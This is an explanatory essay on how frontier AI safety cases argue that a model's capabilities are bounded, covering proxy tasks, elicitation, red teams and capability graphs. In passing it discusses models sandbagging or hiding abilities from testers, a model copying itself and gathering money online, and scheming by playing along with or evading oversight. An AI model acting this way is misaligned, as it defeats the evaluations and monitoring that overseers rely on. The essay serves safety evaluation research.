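# How AI safety cases justify treating a model's capabilities as bounded

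## Safety cases and the assumption of a bounded range

A safety case is a document in which an organisation argues, from evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms have long written them. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI developers have been adapting the method to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. In the simplest safety case for such a model, the developer argues that the model is too weak to do serious harm, for instance that it cannot help a person without technical training attack a power grid.

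Suppose the developer backs this claim with a set of hacking exercises that the model failed. A few staff ran the exercises over a few weeks, with the prompts and software tools they had to hand. The claim also covers ways of attacking a grid that none of the staff thought of, prompts and tools that other people will try later, and any updates the developer may make to the model after release, none of which the exercises tested. To get from the failed exercises to the claim, the developer has to assume that the model's capability range (everything it could be brought to do, and how well) has limits, and that the exercises came close enough to those limits to find them.

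### The parts of a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI practice from the field of safety engineering, dates the first formal safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Other industries adopted the method after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of showing that a product followed fixed design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces this history and places the burden of proof on the developer, so a reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. According to the paper, a safety case needs an objective, such as keeping the yearly probability of an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million (the figure in its illustrative sketch). It also needs arguments that the system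 meets the objective, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the case holds.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) works through an example very close to the power grid. In it, the developer claims that a model cannot raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a more skilled attacker in finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The template takes its vocabulary from Claims Arguments Evidence, an established notation.

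A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false. Claims near the top of a safety case are broad ("the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk"), and those at the bottom are narrow enough to check against a test score. An *argument* is the rule that justifies a step from narrower claims to a broader one. Goemans and colleagues mostly use two such rules, decomposition and substitution. In decomposition, the developer splits a broad claim into parts and argues for each. In substitution, the developer replaces a claim that can't be tested directly with one that can. For example, the claim that the model is poor at finding weaknesses in a grid's software might be replaced with the claim that it fails a set of exercises in finding weaknesses. *Evidence* is whatever supports the claims at the bottom: test results, expert opinion, independent reviews, and occasionally a mathematical proof.

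Each step is only as good as its *side-claim*, the claim that the step is valid. A decomposition needs a side-claim that the parts cover the whole, and a substitution needs one that the test resembles the real task. Some side-claims are true by definition. For example, the template by Goemans and colleagues splits cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, which together cover every possibility. But novel attacks remain hard to address, because nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that does not yet exist. For these, the template relies on monitoring after release and on plans for responding to what the monitoring finds. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches this evidence directly to the claim without arguing why it is enough. Other side-claims are important but have little support. The template assumes, without evidence, that the developer has identified every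 key reason why a test might understate the model's abilities.

A *defeater* is a stated reason why a claim might be false or unsupported. One defeater in the template is that a developer's list of attacks could miss methods that governments keep secret. Another is that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks at which the model happens to do badly. Writing defeaters down gives the developer specific objections to answer and a reviewer specific points to challenge.

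### What a model can do and what it tends to do

"Cannot" is the important word in the power-grid claim. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it *tends* to do. A model that refuses every request for hacking help has a propensity to refuse, but it may still have the capability to help.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter, philosophical account, on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". Testers observe only performance and have to infer capability from it. A model that fails may lack the capability, or it may not have "tried".

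Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference in mathematical form. They start from a standard model of test-taking, in which a system with capability level θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a sets how sharply the probability changes around the point θ = b, at which the system succeeds half the time. More capability always helps. For propensities they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success peaks inside a band and drops off on either side: an agent choosing between gambles can do badly through recklessness or through excessive caution. A failed test is therefore ambiguous. One of their examples is a system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate, which would be less likely to succeed at persuasion for reasons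 that have nothing to do with skill.

In these terms, the developer who makes the power-grid claim is saying that θ is well below b for every dangerous task. This assumes that the dangerous tasks are on the same scale as the easier ones that a tester can safely set.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) use the same distinction to sort safety arguments. An inability argument is the claim that a model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if the developer published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and lifted every restriction. A control argument is the claim that the model could not do so with the developer's safeguards in place. A trustworthiness argument is the claim that the model would not do so even though it could. Of the three, an inability argument requires the least understanding of why a model behaves as it does,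 and Goemans and colleagues call it the simplest and best understood. In 2024, AISI, the British government's institute for testing advanced AI, considered capability tests sufficient for the models of that time when assessing certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control. It added that much more capable models might require other kinds of argument.

### Three assumptions in one word

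Whoever calls a capability range "bounded" assumes several things at once, and they come apart when the claim is written out in full. The power-grid developer's claim has this shape:

for every task d in D, every method e in E and every time t in T: s(d, e, t) < c(d)

Here D is the set of tasks that would let someone do serious harm, E is the set of prompts, tools and further training that anyone could realistically apply to the model, and T is the period of use. The score s(d, e, t) is how well the model does on task d, and c(d) is the score at which that performance becomes dangerous.

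The *list assumption*, which concerns D, is that a finite list can cover the dangerous capabilities. A developer who tested only for the discovery of software flaws would miss a model that writes messages that could trick a grid operator into revealing a password. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, raise the harder possibility that a language model also trained on genomic data might spot biological threats that no human has thought of, and so would not have listed. What belongs on the list is also open to question. Clymer and colleagues count harms on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues point out that this cut-off leaves out other harms from a misbehaving model, such as psychological harm from flattery, and ask who gets to decide. Goemans and colleagues call dealing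 with uncertainty about the list's completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for safety cases of this kind.

The *ceiling assumption*, which concerns s and E, is that each task on the list has a highest level the model could reach by any realistic method, and that testers can estimate that level. Estimating it requires elicitation, the effort to get the model to perform at its best. Often testers cannot set the dangerous task at all. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes, nobody can check whether an amateur with AI help could really build a bioweapon, but testers can check whether a model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. The multiple-choice test is a proxy task, a testable stand-in for building the weapon, so the ceiling that testers estimate is for the proxy task.

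The *duration assumption*, which concerns T, is that the list and the ceilings hold for as long as people use the model. Clymer and colleagues tie every safety case to a "deployment window", after which the developer must have the system reassessed. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in scaffolds (software around a model that gives it tools, memory or a procedure to follow), and for some further training. It requires a new safety case once that allowance is used up. Developers need such safety buffers because, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* observes, they cannot run evaluations constantly. No buffer works well for a model that can learn new capabilities on its own. Barnett and Thiergart argue that such a model no longer has a fixed capability profile to bound.

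Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. In the phishing example, the assumption about the list fails, though the model may be as poor at finding software flaws as the tests suggested. If better tools were available on the day of the test but the testers didn't know about them, the assumption about the ceiling fails. If somebody invents those tools six months later, the assumption about duration fails instead. A developer who reports only that a model scored below the threshold gives evidence only about the ceiling, for the listed tasks and on the date of the test. The other two assumptions need separate support.

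### One success against many failures

The opposite of the formula above is that, for some task, method and time, the model reaches the dangerous level, and a single example is enough to prove it. Barnett and Thiergart write that completing a task "conclusively establishes" that a model has the capability. The result is a lower bound on what the model can do. An upper bound is a claim about every prompt, tool and user, and no number of failed runs can test them all.

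Even the lower bound is firm only for the task that the model did. Barnett and Thiergart note that if a model correctly answers 60 per cent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions, one can predict a similar score on other questions from the same set, but the model might do much better or worse at real attacks, which do not come from that set. They worry that it might do better, and so be more dangerous than its score suggests.

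Researchers disagree about how strongly evidence can support an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations cannot establish one. They do not count a model's failure on a test, taken by itself, as proof or even as strong evidence, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have seen the best the model can do. Clymer and colleagues, however, rate inability arguments as potentially strong, provided that the developer shows a wide margin between what the model does and what would be dangerous. Their example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Nobody has tried every prompt on it, yet hardly anyone thinks it could bring down a power grid. That judgment seems right, and it shows that people can have well-founded upper bounds without exhaustive tests. But GPT-2 is an easy case because its abilities fall so far short of dangerous ones. Clymer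 and colleagues rate inability arguments as weak for very powerful systems, which would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities in question.

The dispute also depends on whose efforts count towards E. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse by people, testers need to consider only what people could get out of the model. Testers who were better at this than any attacker could in principle rule out misuse, though Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations come close. But a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes might hide abilities during the test, or later use ones that no tester managed to bring out. Mahran (2026) concludes more generally, in the preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception*, that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model cooperated with the test.

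### Designed systems and trained models

The asymmetry also holds for bridges and aircraft. No engineer has tested an aircraft in every gust of wind, but people still fly because engineers have reasons for confidence that do not come from testing.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes those grounds. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power design a system to a precise specification. They look for possible failures with systematic techniques such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could produce it. They add redundant parts and physical barriers. They understand how the components behave, and the same inputs give the same outputs. Once the system has passed against fixed requirements, its safety case largely stands until the design changes, and aircraft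 software stays frozen after certification. Engineers therefore have grounds for each assumption before the first test. The analysis of failures supports the list, the design supports the ceiling, and the frozen configuration supports the duration.

The developer of a large language model has no specification of where its abilities end. The model is trained on a low-level objective, such as predicting the next fragment of text, using a large amount of largely unsorted data, and the developer finds out afterwards what it has learned to do. Its abilities can change with its scale, with further training, and with the prompts, tools and workflows that surround it. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model may not control, or even know, when that model changes.

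Lee and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases in other industries already deal with probabilities, human operators and systems that drift in use. The difference, they argue, is that much of the uncertainty now arises after the design work, during evaluation and use. They accept this and want developers to keep revising their safety cases as they learn more. Feakins and colleagues instead want developers to begin their cases earlier, with choices about training data and training methods. They argue that aircraft engines are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the argument. In their view, AI developers have mostly built their cases on this kind of test evidence.

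Both positions leave the inability argument open to challenge. Until developers can predict from how a model was made what it will be unable to do, they have to rely almost entirely on tests to justify an upper bound on its capabilities, and tests directly establish only lower bounds.

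## How an inability argument narrows what must be tested

People can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually. A developer who wants to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous therefore has to replace an open-ended question (could anyone do serious harm with this model, in any way?) with a short list of tests. Most of an inability argument consists of reasons for thinking that those tests are enough.

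### The six premises

Clymer and colleagues give the argument a standard form. It begins with a red team, a group of people who think like attackers on the developer's behalf. The developer then has to defend six premises:

1. The red team has identified strategies by which users, or the model itself, could cause an unacceptable outcome if nobody restricted the model.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a model that cannot do them cannot carry out the strategies either.
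3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which here means further training aimed at those tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has at the tasks.
5. The model will go on failing the tasks throughout the deployment window, even if it learns from use or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users and with the model at finding harmful strategies.

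Leaving time aside, the reasoning has a simple logical form. Let H mean that the model brings about serious harm, Sᵢ that somebody (or the model) carries out strategy i, and Pᵢ that the model can do the proxy task for that strategy. Then:

H → (S₁ or S₂ or … or Sₙ)

Sᵢ → Pᵢ, for every i

not P₁, not P₂, …, not Pₙ

therefore, not H

The logic is valid, so any mistake must be in the premises. These are that the list of strategies is complete, that each proxy task is an unavoidable part of its strategy, and that the model cannot do any of the tasks. Testing the model can check only the third premise. To do so, red-teamers can do the proxy tasks themselves, record how they did them and train the model on the recordings. If the model still fails, Clymer and colleagues count this as strong evidence that it cannot do the task, at least by the methods in the recordings.

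A proxy task can be far easier than the strategy it stands for, and a model that passes it may still be harmless. But a model that fails the task must be unable to carry out the strategy, and this condition is hard to meet. An illustrative table by Clymer and colleagues includes a strategy in which a model survives and copies itself on the internet, paying its own expenses until it has built up large financial resources. The proxy task is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. But a model that got its money by selling software or by theft wouldn't need such an account, so it could fail the proxy task and still carry out the strategy.

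Clymer and colleagues accept that any red team's list of strategies will be incomplete. They ask the developer to show only that the red team can compete with users and with the model itself at finding strategies. For malicious users, that means working out who they are, what resources they have and how strongly they want to cause a catastrophe.

### From overall risk to a test score

The template by Goemans and colleagues applies the same reasoning to hacking, in smaller steps. Its top-level claim is that the AI system poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. They don't define "unacceptable" with a number because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a frontier model against a numerical limit. They then divide the overall risk into domains, such as cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and develop only the cyberattack domain.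 This division needs a side-claim that the developer has found every major domain and that risks that are acceptable individually don't add up to an unacceptable total.

Next, they split cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, and split the conventional ones into risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. There are seven tiers of attacker, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. The three methods they name are finding and exploiting software flaws, writing malicious software, and sending personalised messages that trick people into giving away secrets. A target can be critical infrastructure, specially hardened critical infrastructure, or anything else. An AI model gives an attacker "uplift" if it raises the attacker to the level of a higher tier, so only the lower six tiers can receive it. Even this unfinished list yields 6 × 3 × 3 =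 54 risk models.

The definition of uplift narrows the problem. A criminal group that uses a model to send a hundred times as many fraudulent messages, each no better than before, has received no uplift under this definition. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for a fuller account that would cover larger and more frequent attacks. They also suggest that attacks by a model acting on its own may need attention.

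In the one risk model developed down to the level of test results, a technical non-expert finds or exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. This person, who might be a data analyst or engineer, has little or no knowledge of security and can spend up to $1,000 and several weeks on the attempt. The developer claims that the AI model cannot raise the non-expert to the next tier, that of an apprentice with one to three years of professional security experience.

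Developers cannot responsibly test a model on a working power grid, so the template uses Capture-The-Flag exercises instead. In these, the player has to find a "flag", usually a random string of characters, hidden in a practice system. The player either finds the flag or does not, so a computer can mark the result. One set of exercises tests whether the model can discover weaknesses, and another tests whether it can exploit them. The discovery exercises range from locating a known flaw, given a brief description, to finding complex flaws that existing tools miss.

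To turn a model's score into a claim about attackers, the developer needs to know how well people do on the same exercises using only internet search. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the discovery set has 40 exercises, of which non-experts solve 4 on average and apprentices solve 14. The threshold is then 14, and a model that solves 9 by itself is well below it.

But the developer's claim is about what a non-expert could do with the model, and the score of 9 is for the model alone. If the 9 exercises it solved include none of the 4 that a typical non-expert solves, the two can already solve 13 between them, and by working together they might solve some that neither could solve alone. One kind of test may therefore not be enough, and the template allows several. In a human uplift experiment, people attempt the exercises while chatting with the model. In an automated evaluation, the model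 works as an agent, either alone or with hints from a tester. The automated evaluation covers an attacker who builds such an agent, which may be more capable than the same attacker using a chat window. Experiments with people test the claim about uplift more directly, but they are expensive, and volunteers may be less determined than real attackers. Goemans and colleagues concede that the shortage of reliable data from such experiments makes an inability case less credible.

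At the lowest level of this branch of the argument, the developer reports the scores, along with evidence that the testers made no serious errors and drew out the model's best performance. The conclusion follows only if every step holds. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated that even a seven-part fragment of the template requires about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part to give 95 per cent overall.

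### What happens to attacks that nobody has thought of

The glossary in Goemans and colleagues' paper leaves a gap between conventional and novel attacks, although they treat the two categories as covering every attack by definition. It defines a conventional attack as one that uses techniques that are well understood and already seen in practice, and a novel attack as a possible future one that uses speculative AI capabilities for methods as yet unknown. A technique that researchers have published but no attacker has used fits neither definition.

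A developer can close this gap by defining novel attacks as all those that are not conventional. The two branches then cover every attack, but any attack the developer cannot list falls into the novel branch, which is as open-ended as the original question.

The template supports the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks" with monitoring and response plans instead of tests. Goemans and colleagues want the monitoring to cover the model, the products that other people build on it and cyber threats more broadly, probably with help from government agencies and specialist firms. They want the plans to include a written procedure for revising the safety case when a new risk is discovered, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. They also record two defeaters: harm might occur before the people monitoring could notice and respond, and a developer has strong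 incentives not to withdraw a model from the market.

The objection by Feakins and colleagues, that this claim has evidence but no argument, could pass for a complaint about how to draw a diagram. It looks more serious once someone tries to write the missing argument, which would need at least four steps:

- Every dangerous new kind of attack leaves traces in something that the developer monitors.
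- Somebody recognises the traces before the harm becomes serious.
- The developer decides to act, despite the cost.
- The action stops the attacks.

The defeaters about speed and incentives cast doubt on the second and third of these, and the fourth fails if people have already downloaded the model. Even if all four held, they would show only that the developer could contain the damage from a novel attack, not that the system poses no risk of one.

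The argument would also depend on safeguards in the novel branch, where the claim rests on monitoring and shutdown. In the conventional branch, the developer claims that the model is harmless even without safeguards. The novel branch is therefore closer to what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, and a case built on this template is an inability argument only for the kinds of attack that people already know about. Clymer and colleagues require anyone who makes a control argument to keep the model's weights secure, so a developer who publishes the weights cannot use one.

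### The easiest route to harm

The 54 or more conventional risk models are still a lot to test thoroughly, so Goemans and colleagues ask developers to evaluate at least the "easiest" ones, which require the least sophisticated capabilities that could cause harm. They reason that if an AI model cannot help with these, it is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere.

This reasoning is sound if a single number describes how capable a model is. In the test-taking formula given earlier, a model whose capability θ is well below the difficulty b of an easy task is even further below the difficulty of a hard one. A developer could then test only the easy task and, if the model does badly on it, infer that it would do at least as badly on the hard one.

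The inference fails for a model with several skills that do not improve together. Suppose there are two routes to disabling an electricity substation. The route people find easier consists of 20 routine steps with existing tools, all of which an apprentice could do. The harder route depends on one step, finding an unknown flaw in the control software by reading its code, which normally takes a specialist. If a model gets each routine step right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes the easier route in 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, of its attempts. Suppose the same model is very good at reading code and finds the flaw in 40 per cent of its attempts. A developer that regards a 20 per cent success rate as dangerous and tests only the easier route will judge the model safe, even though it succeeds on the harder route at twice that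 rate.

The attacker's skill can also upset the ordering. Suppose a model writes attack code that is nearly right. A data analyst cannot find the mistake, so the AI system adds nothing in the easiest risk model. But a practitioner with five years' experience corrects it in an hour and might now be able to work at the level of an expert. This is uplift by the template's definition, and a test with non-experts would miss it.

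A model's failure on an easier route to harm could justify ruling out harder routes if each harder route included the easier one. For example, a model that cannot find security flaws cannot carry out an attack that requires it to find one itself. But an attacker might buy details of a flaw from someone else and need the model only to exploit it. To rely on this inference, the developer needs to know which capabilities depend on which, and a ranking of tasks by how hard people find them does not show that.

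Clymer and colleagues want an inability argument to show a wide margin, which they propose measuring with easier versions of the dangerous task. If the model completes only one of the easiest versions, the margin is the remaining distance to the real attack. This is more convincing than a comparison between different routes, provided that the easier versions require the same skills. For example, the real attack with hints from the tester is a better easy version than an unrelated exercise that people find simple.

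In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) use the term "felicitous falsehoods" for simplifications that are not strictly accurate but may be true enough for the decision at hand. They recommend that developers look for these in a safety case and check whether each one is true enough. The assumption that difficulty follows a single scale is an obvious candidate. It does little damage when a model fails at almost everything, but it is much riskier when a model does well on some skills and badly on others, because a low score on the easy route is then weak evidence about the other routes.

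### The claims that nothing is missing

At each narrowing step, the developer needs a side-claim that nothing important has been left out. Goemans and colleagues' support for these side-claims varies a good deal.

| Narrowing step | Side-claim | Support in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk to risk domains | The domains cover every major risk, and their total is acceptable | Outside assessments, standard hazard analyses |
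| Cyber risk to conventional and novel attacks | The two categories cover every attack | None, because it is supposed to be true by definition |
| Conventional attacks to risk models | The developer has chosen the right risk models | Risk modelling by outside authorities, external review |
| Risk model to proxy tasks | A model that fails the tasks poses no concern under this risk model | Experiments, expert judgement |
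| Adequacy of proxy tasks to tasks and thresholds | Nothing else about the proxy tasks matters | None |
| Proxy tasks to evaluation setups | The chosen setups address the risk model | Expert input |
| Evaluation setup to results | The testers brought out the model's abilities | Records of the testers' methods, reviews, fine-tuning results |
| Under-elicitation to its causes | Weak efforts by testers and sandbagging by the model are the only key causes | None |

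Three of the side-claims have no evidence behind them. The one about conventional and novel attacks is harmless if the developer settles the definitions, because the real difficulty then lies in the argument about novel attacks. The one about proxy tasks is more of a problem. Goemans and colleagues assume that nothing else can be wrong if the tasks and thresholds are adequate, yet one of their own defeaters seems to fall outside both. They warn that scores within and between sets of exercises may interact, so adding them up does not show everything the model can do in practice. A model might score poorly on discovery and exploitation separately, but do better when it can try out a suspected flaw and use what it learns to look for the next. The third side-claim, about the causes of under-elicitation, matters because any further cause would make the scores too low without anyone having looked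 for it.

Much of the evidence of completeness that the template does provide for is expert judgement. Experts can point out a risk model missing from a list, but their failure to find one does not show that the list is complete. Buhl and colleagues regard the choice of capabilities and thresholds as a core challenge for inability arguments. In 2024 they described the available methods for justifying this choice, such as structured expert consultation, public input and forecasting, as at a relatively early stage.

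Part of the trouble may be the direction in which people write safety cases. An author starts from the claim that a system is safe and works down to evidence for it, whereas a risk modeller starts from possible events and follows chains of cause and effect. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) contrasts the two methods and warns that the first can give an incomplete picture of the risks. It also cites the safety researcher Leveson's criticism that people who write safety cases tend to concentrate on evidence that a system is safe and unconsciously disregard the rest. The paper proposes doing risk modelling as well and using the results as an input to the safety case.

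Feakins and colleagues also point out that, in established practice, safety engineers first describe the system and its setting and identify the hazards, then base their safety argument on that work. The template calls for a risk analysis, but it offers only a few example risk models and little guidance on how to find the others. According to Feakins and colleagues, none of the work on AI safety cases that they surveyed, including the template and the six-premise argument, had been formally peer reviewed.

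Goemans and colleagues see completeness as perhaps the core challenge. They attribute the difficulty to the opacity of frontier models and the very large number of ways in which they can act. They suggest future research on how to combine several pieces of evidence that are inadequate separately, and how to update a safety assessment as new evidence comes in. Until that research succeeds, a developer who uses the template should say that the completeness of the list is a judgement, and whose it is.

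### Why misuse is the easier case

How much it matters that a list of possible harms is incomplete depends on who might find the missing ones. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out three assumptions behind any attempt to show by testing that an existing model is not dangerous: that the evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could do harm, that a model that fails the proxy tasks cannot do the dangerous ones, and that the evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities. They ask whether a developer could justify each assumption, first for people who misuse the model and then for a model that causes harm on its own.

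When evaluators test for misuse, they need to find only the routes to harm that malicious people could find. They can choose good proxy tasks if they understand those routes as well as the attackers do. They can also give themselves better access to the model than attackers will have. For example, they can fine-tune a version that has had no safety training, while the public can reach the finished model only through an online interface that the developer monitors. Barnett and Thiergart think all of this may be possible, though hard against a well-resourced opponent such as a state.

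None of these comparisons helps with a model that acts on its own. It might notice routes to harm that no human would, or follow a known route so differently from a person that it doesn't need the skill the proxy task tests. Evaluators would also have to elicit close to the model's full abilities, because eliciting more than a human attacker could is no longer enough. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could currently justify the assumptions about proxy tasks and full elicitation in this setting, and that the assumption about routes to harm may be substantially harder to justify than it is for misuse.

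The contrast is persuasive, but it somewhat understates how hard it is to test for misuse. Evaluators have better access than attackers only while the developer controls the model. In the strict form of the inability argument, the developer claims that the model would be harmless even if its weights were published, and attackers could then fine-tune it just as the evaluators did. Attackers can also ask the model for ideas, and it may suggest a route to harm that its evaluators missed. Clymer and colleagues therefore require a red team that can compete with an attacker and the model working together.

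The template's example of a technical non-expert is about as favourable as a developer could choose. A professional security team can reasonably claim to know more ways of attacking a power grid than a data analyst with $1,000 and a few weeks, at least if the model generates few strategies of its own. To rule out strategies that a model might devise by itself, Clymer and colleagues suggest evaluating how well it can plan. A poor result would be useful evidence, but it would support another inability argument, this time about planning, and the developer would again have to show that the tests covered every kind of planning that could matter.

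## Whether a model's capabilities can be listed

A red team, however good, can list all of a model's dangerous capabilities only if the model's range of capabilities is small enough or regular enough to write down. Even a finite range can be far too large to write down.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fixed model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens has (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. That number is finite, but a machine testing a trillion inputs a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁰ of them.

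A list of capabilities is a compressed description of how a model behaves. The entry "can add two three-digit numbers", for example, covers 810,000 different sums, so a developer doesn't need to list each input. A safety case needs a list that is short enough to test and still predicts what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried.

It is hard to predict which problems a model will solve. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out that language models may solve very hard college-level mathematics problems yet struggle with some basic arithmetic. The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on problems from an American mathematics competition. According to Zhou and colleagues, that score barely helps to estimate whether the model will solve a particular problem from the same competition, even one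 known to be very easy or very difficult.

Even an exhaustive search through the inputs would produce a record of outputs rather than a list of capabilities, and somebody would still have to recognise the dangerous outputs. A page of letters could be the genetic sequence of a working pathogen or nonsense, and the record alone does not show which.

### Combinations of skills

Suppose somebody did manage to list 1,000 basic skills. A dangerous task may need several of them at once, and the number of ways to choose 5 skills out of 1,000 is

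(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) presents a test based on this kind of arithmetic. It draws on a theory by Arora and Goyal, two of the paper's co-authors, which implies that a model can become competent at combinations of skills that never occurred together in its training data. The test uses 101 language skills, such as metaphor and the red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. The evaluator picks k skills and one topic at random, and the model has to write a short text on the topic that uses all k skills. Another model marks the text on its use of each skill, its relevance to the topic, whether it makes sense, and its length.

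GPT-4 graded the answers, and the best of three attempts counted. GPT-4 itself got full marks on 94 per cent of combinations of two skills, 52 per cent of combinations of four and 29 per cent of combinations of six. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, fell from 53 per cent at two skills to 8 per cent at four. Most of the other models tested could hardly combine three skills.

Yu and colleagues then estimated how many of GPT-4's successes could have been repeats of something in its training data. They used a stricter version of the test, which left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name. GPT-4 got full marks on about 12 per cent of the five-skill combinations. From the frequency of the skills and topics in a large public collection of text, they calculated that at most 7 per cent of all such combinations were likely to occur in training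 data. So more than a third of the successes (at least 5 of the 12 percentage points) must have been new. The calculation assumes that skills occur independently of one another in ordinary text, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs.

If the estimate is roughly right, a developer cannot find out what a model can do by searching its training data. But the figure of 8.25 trillion overstates the problem, because GPT-4 failed at many combinations and most of those it managed are of no interest to an attacker. Yu and colleagues note that a few hundred runs are enough to estimate a model's average performance reliably. However, an average provides little reassurance in a safety case. If a model succeeded at one combination in a million, it would succeed at about 8 million in total, and a few hundred random tests would almost certainly miss all of them.

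Training can also change how well a model combines skills. Yu and colleagues reported preliminary results in which fine-tuning on example texts raised scores somewhat. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) followed this up by fine-tuning models on texts that combined one, two or three skills, then testing them on combinations of up to five, including skills absent from the fine-tuning. The absent skills matter most for a safety case, because a model that improves on them has become better at combining skills in general. It can then manage more combinations even though nobody has added a skill to the list.

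Yao (2025) starts from a similar point in *The Alignment Trap* but reaches a much more sweeping conclusion, that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. He argues that people use machine learning because they cannot write down every rule for complex behaviour, and that making a model safe would require comprehensive examples of rules that nobody can fully specify. But he assumes that a model learns a rule only from comprehensive examples, and GPT-4's success with unseen combinations is evidence against that. The ability to generalise from incomplete examples makes a model's capabilities hard to list, but it may also help the model follow a safety rule in new situations.

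### Graphs of component capabilities

Since nobody can test every combination, a developer needs a short description from which to work out the rest. One option is to break each dangerous capability into components and draw how they depend on one another. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, describe this as a procedure with four steps:

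1. Draw a graph whose nodes are capabilities and whose arrows show which capabilities depend on or influence which others.
2. Choose tasks that measure the capabilities in the graph.
3. Run each task and turn the result into a probability that the model can do it.
4. Combine these probabilities into one for the dangerous capability at the top.

They think most tests for dangerous capabilities already follow this pattern, although evaluators usually don't draw the graph or assign explicit probabilities. The procedure therefore describes common practice and does not come with a record of successful forecasts.

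The last step can go wrong if testers assume that the capabilities are independent. Suppose a model needs three capabilities to disable a substation, and testers estimate its chance of success at 30 per cent for finding a flaw, 50 per cent for writing code to exploit it and 40 per cent for avoiding detection. If the three are independent, the overall probability is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6 per cent. If the model tends to succeed at all three together, the probability could be as high as 30 per cent, and if it never does, the probability is zero. The graph shows that all three capabilities matter, but testers need further evidence about how often the model succeeds at all of them in the same attempt.

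A missing node can distort the estimate more. If tricking an operator into revealing a password would work one time in four, a graph that leaves out persuasion still gives 6 per cent. Balesni and colleagues assume that the graph is complete, but say there is no agreed way to ensure this. They also assume that the tests cover every node, or that poor results on the existing tests strongly predict poor results on the missing ones.

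A graph can shorten the list considerably if many routes to harm pass through the same node. Balesni and colleagues define scheming as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. To scheme, a system must at least be able to work out that someone with opposing goals oversees it, and to act on this by playing along or evading the oversight. If a model cannot do this reasoning, a developer can rule out every harm that depends on scheming without listing those harms. But Balesni and colleagues also describe a route that bypasses this node. Someone could fine-tune a model to insert security flaws into critical software, and the model could then do so without being able to devise such a plan itself. An expert noticed this route, but the graph would omit any route that nobody thought to add.

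### Factors and rated scales

If performance on many tasks rises and falls together, a developer may be able to predict results on untested tasks from a few numbers. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked for such numbers in the scores of 77 publicly available models on eight standard benchmarks, which covered subjects such as general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages of the scores that best account for the differences between models. The first component, close to an overall average, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation. Adding a second component for reasoning and a third for programming raised this to about 97 per cent.

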